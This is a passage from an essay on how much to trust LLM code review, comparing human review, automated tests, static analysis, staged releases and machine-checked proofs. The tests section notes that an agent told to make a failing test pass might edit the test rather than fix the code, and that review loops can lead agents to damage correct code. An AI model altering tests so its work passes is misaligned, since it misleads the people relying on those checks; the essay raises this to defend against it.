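Letting the LLM approve low-risk changes without human review lets through four more low-risk defects and saves people from reading 600 changes. Many teams would accept that. Letting it approve every change doubles the number of more serious defects that get through, compared with using it as an adviser.

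The second row assumes that people read just as carefully after the LLM has reviewed the change. If they relax and miss 70% of defective changes instead of 40%, about 16 defective changes get through, more than the 14 in the third row. So a team might do better to have people read 400 changes carefully than skim 1,000. This is the best practical argument for letting an LLM approve some changes without human review.

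It works only if the team can tell which changes are low-risk. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, suggests judging how much review a change needs by how much harm a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. These criteria are sensible, but the diff doesn't always show enough to apply them. A classifier could easily call the checkout change low-risk, because the change is short and the problem is in a file it doesn't touch.

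File paths have the same weakness, though they are predictable. Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, recommends letting classifiers add reviewers but never remove them. A team could then start with fixed rules about which files need human review, and a classifier's mistake could waste a reviewer's time but couldn't remove a required check. Mawer also criticises Anthropic's permissive starter policy for not protecting the files that steer agents. Those files deserve strict protection because a bad change can affect everything the agents write afterwards.

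False rejections also do more harm when no person is involved. A developer can ignore a mistaken objection, but an agent in a repair loop may change working code to satisfy it. In experiments with this kind of loop, Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) found that some repairs fixed real failures and others made improvements that the tests didn't measure. As the title indicates, review can also damage correct code, which happened in Xiang and colleagues' experiment too.

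### Checks that don't rely on a reader's judgement

Automated tests run the code, so a reassuring description can't influence the result. They are a much better check when the author can't edit them, because an agent that has to make a failing test pass might change the test instead of the code. A team can keep the tests where the agent can't write, or require a person to approve any change to them. Conditions in Claude Approvals can't read test results, so Anthropic tells teams to keep their tests as a separate required check in GitHub.

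Tests cover only what somebody thought to check. All 90 Django patches that Shen and colleagues used had passed their ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong. New features also need new tests, and if the same agent writes both the code and the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding. Someone else could write the tests from the original request, but that takes some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

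Static analysis, which checks code against fixed rules, gives the same answer each time. Mehrpour and LaToza (2023), in *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, examined 1,323 defects that reviewers had pointed out in 493 pull requests, and turned each into a rule that a tool might check. They estimated that static analysis tools could in principle detect 76% of these defects. But in earlier studies they cite, one existing tool detected only 16% of the issues found in code review, and three others together detected 4.5% of 594 real bugs.

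Much of the gap concerns rules specific to a project, which somebody would have to write. For example, a rule that all stored discounts must go through one shared component might have prevented the checkout bug, but the shop would have had to foresee the problem. Catching the other 24% of defects takes judgement, such as deciding whether a name describes what a constant is used for. The 76% also covers only defects that reviewers noticed, so we can't infer from it how many missed defects a tool would catch.

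A staged release limits the harm from defects that get through review. The Claude Code team puts changes behind flags, which turn features on or off. Wang explains that Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and other users then get it gradually. If something breaks, the team can turn the feature off or return to the previous version.

A staged release works well for crashes, which people notice quickly, but not for faults that are rare or easy to miss. A bug that affects one order in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 orders, and the expired discounts might never be noticed. Returning to the old version also can't undo some damage, such as the theft of data, so a staged release can't replace a security review.

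A machine-checked proof gives the strongest guarantee. Someone states a property that the program must have, and a proof checker verifies every step of a proof that the program has this property for all the inputs covered. The checker rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so an LLM can write the proof without weakening the guarantee. However, writing a proof can take a lot of expert work.

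A proof also guarantees only the property it is about. Somebody has to choose that property and state it correctly, which requires the same knowledge of intent that LLM reviewers often lack. If the shop tried to prove that no order could use an expired discount, the attempt would fail and expose the checkout bug. The shop would miss the bug if it proved only that the checkout page never crashes.
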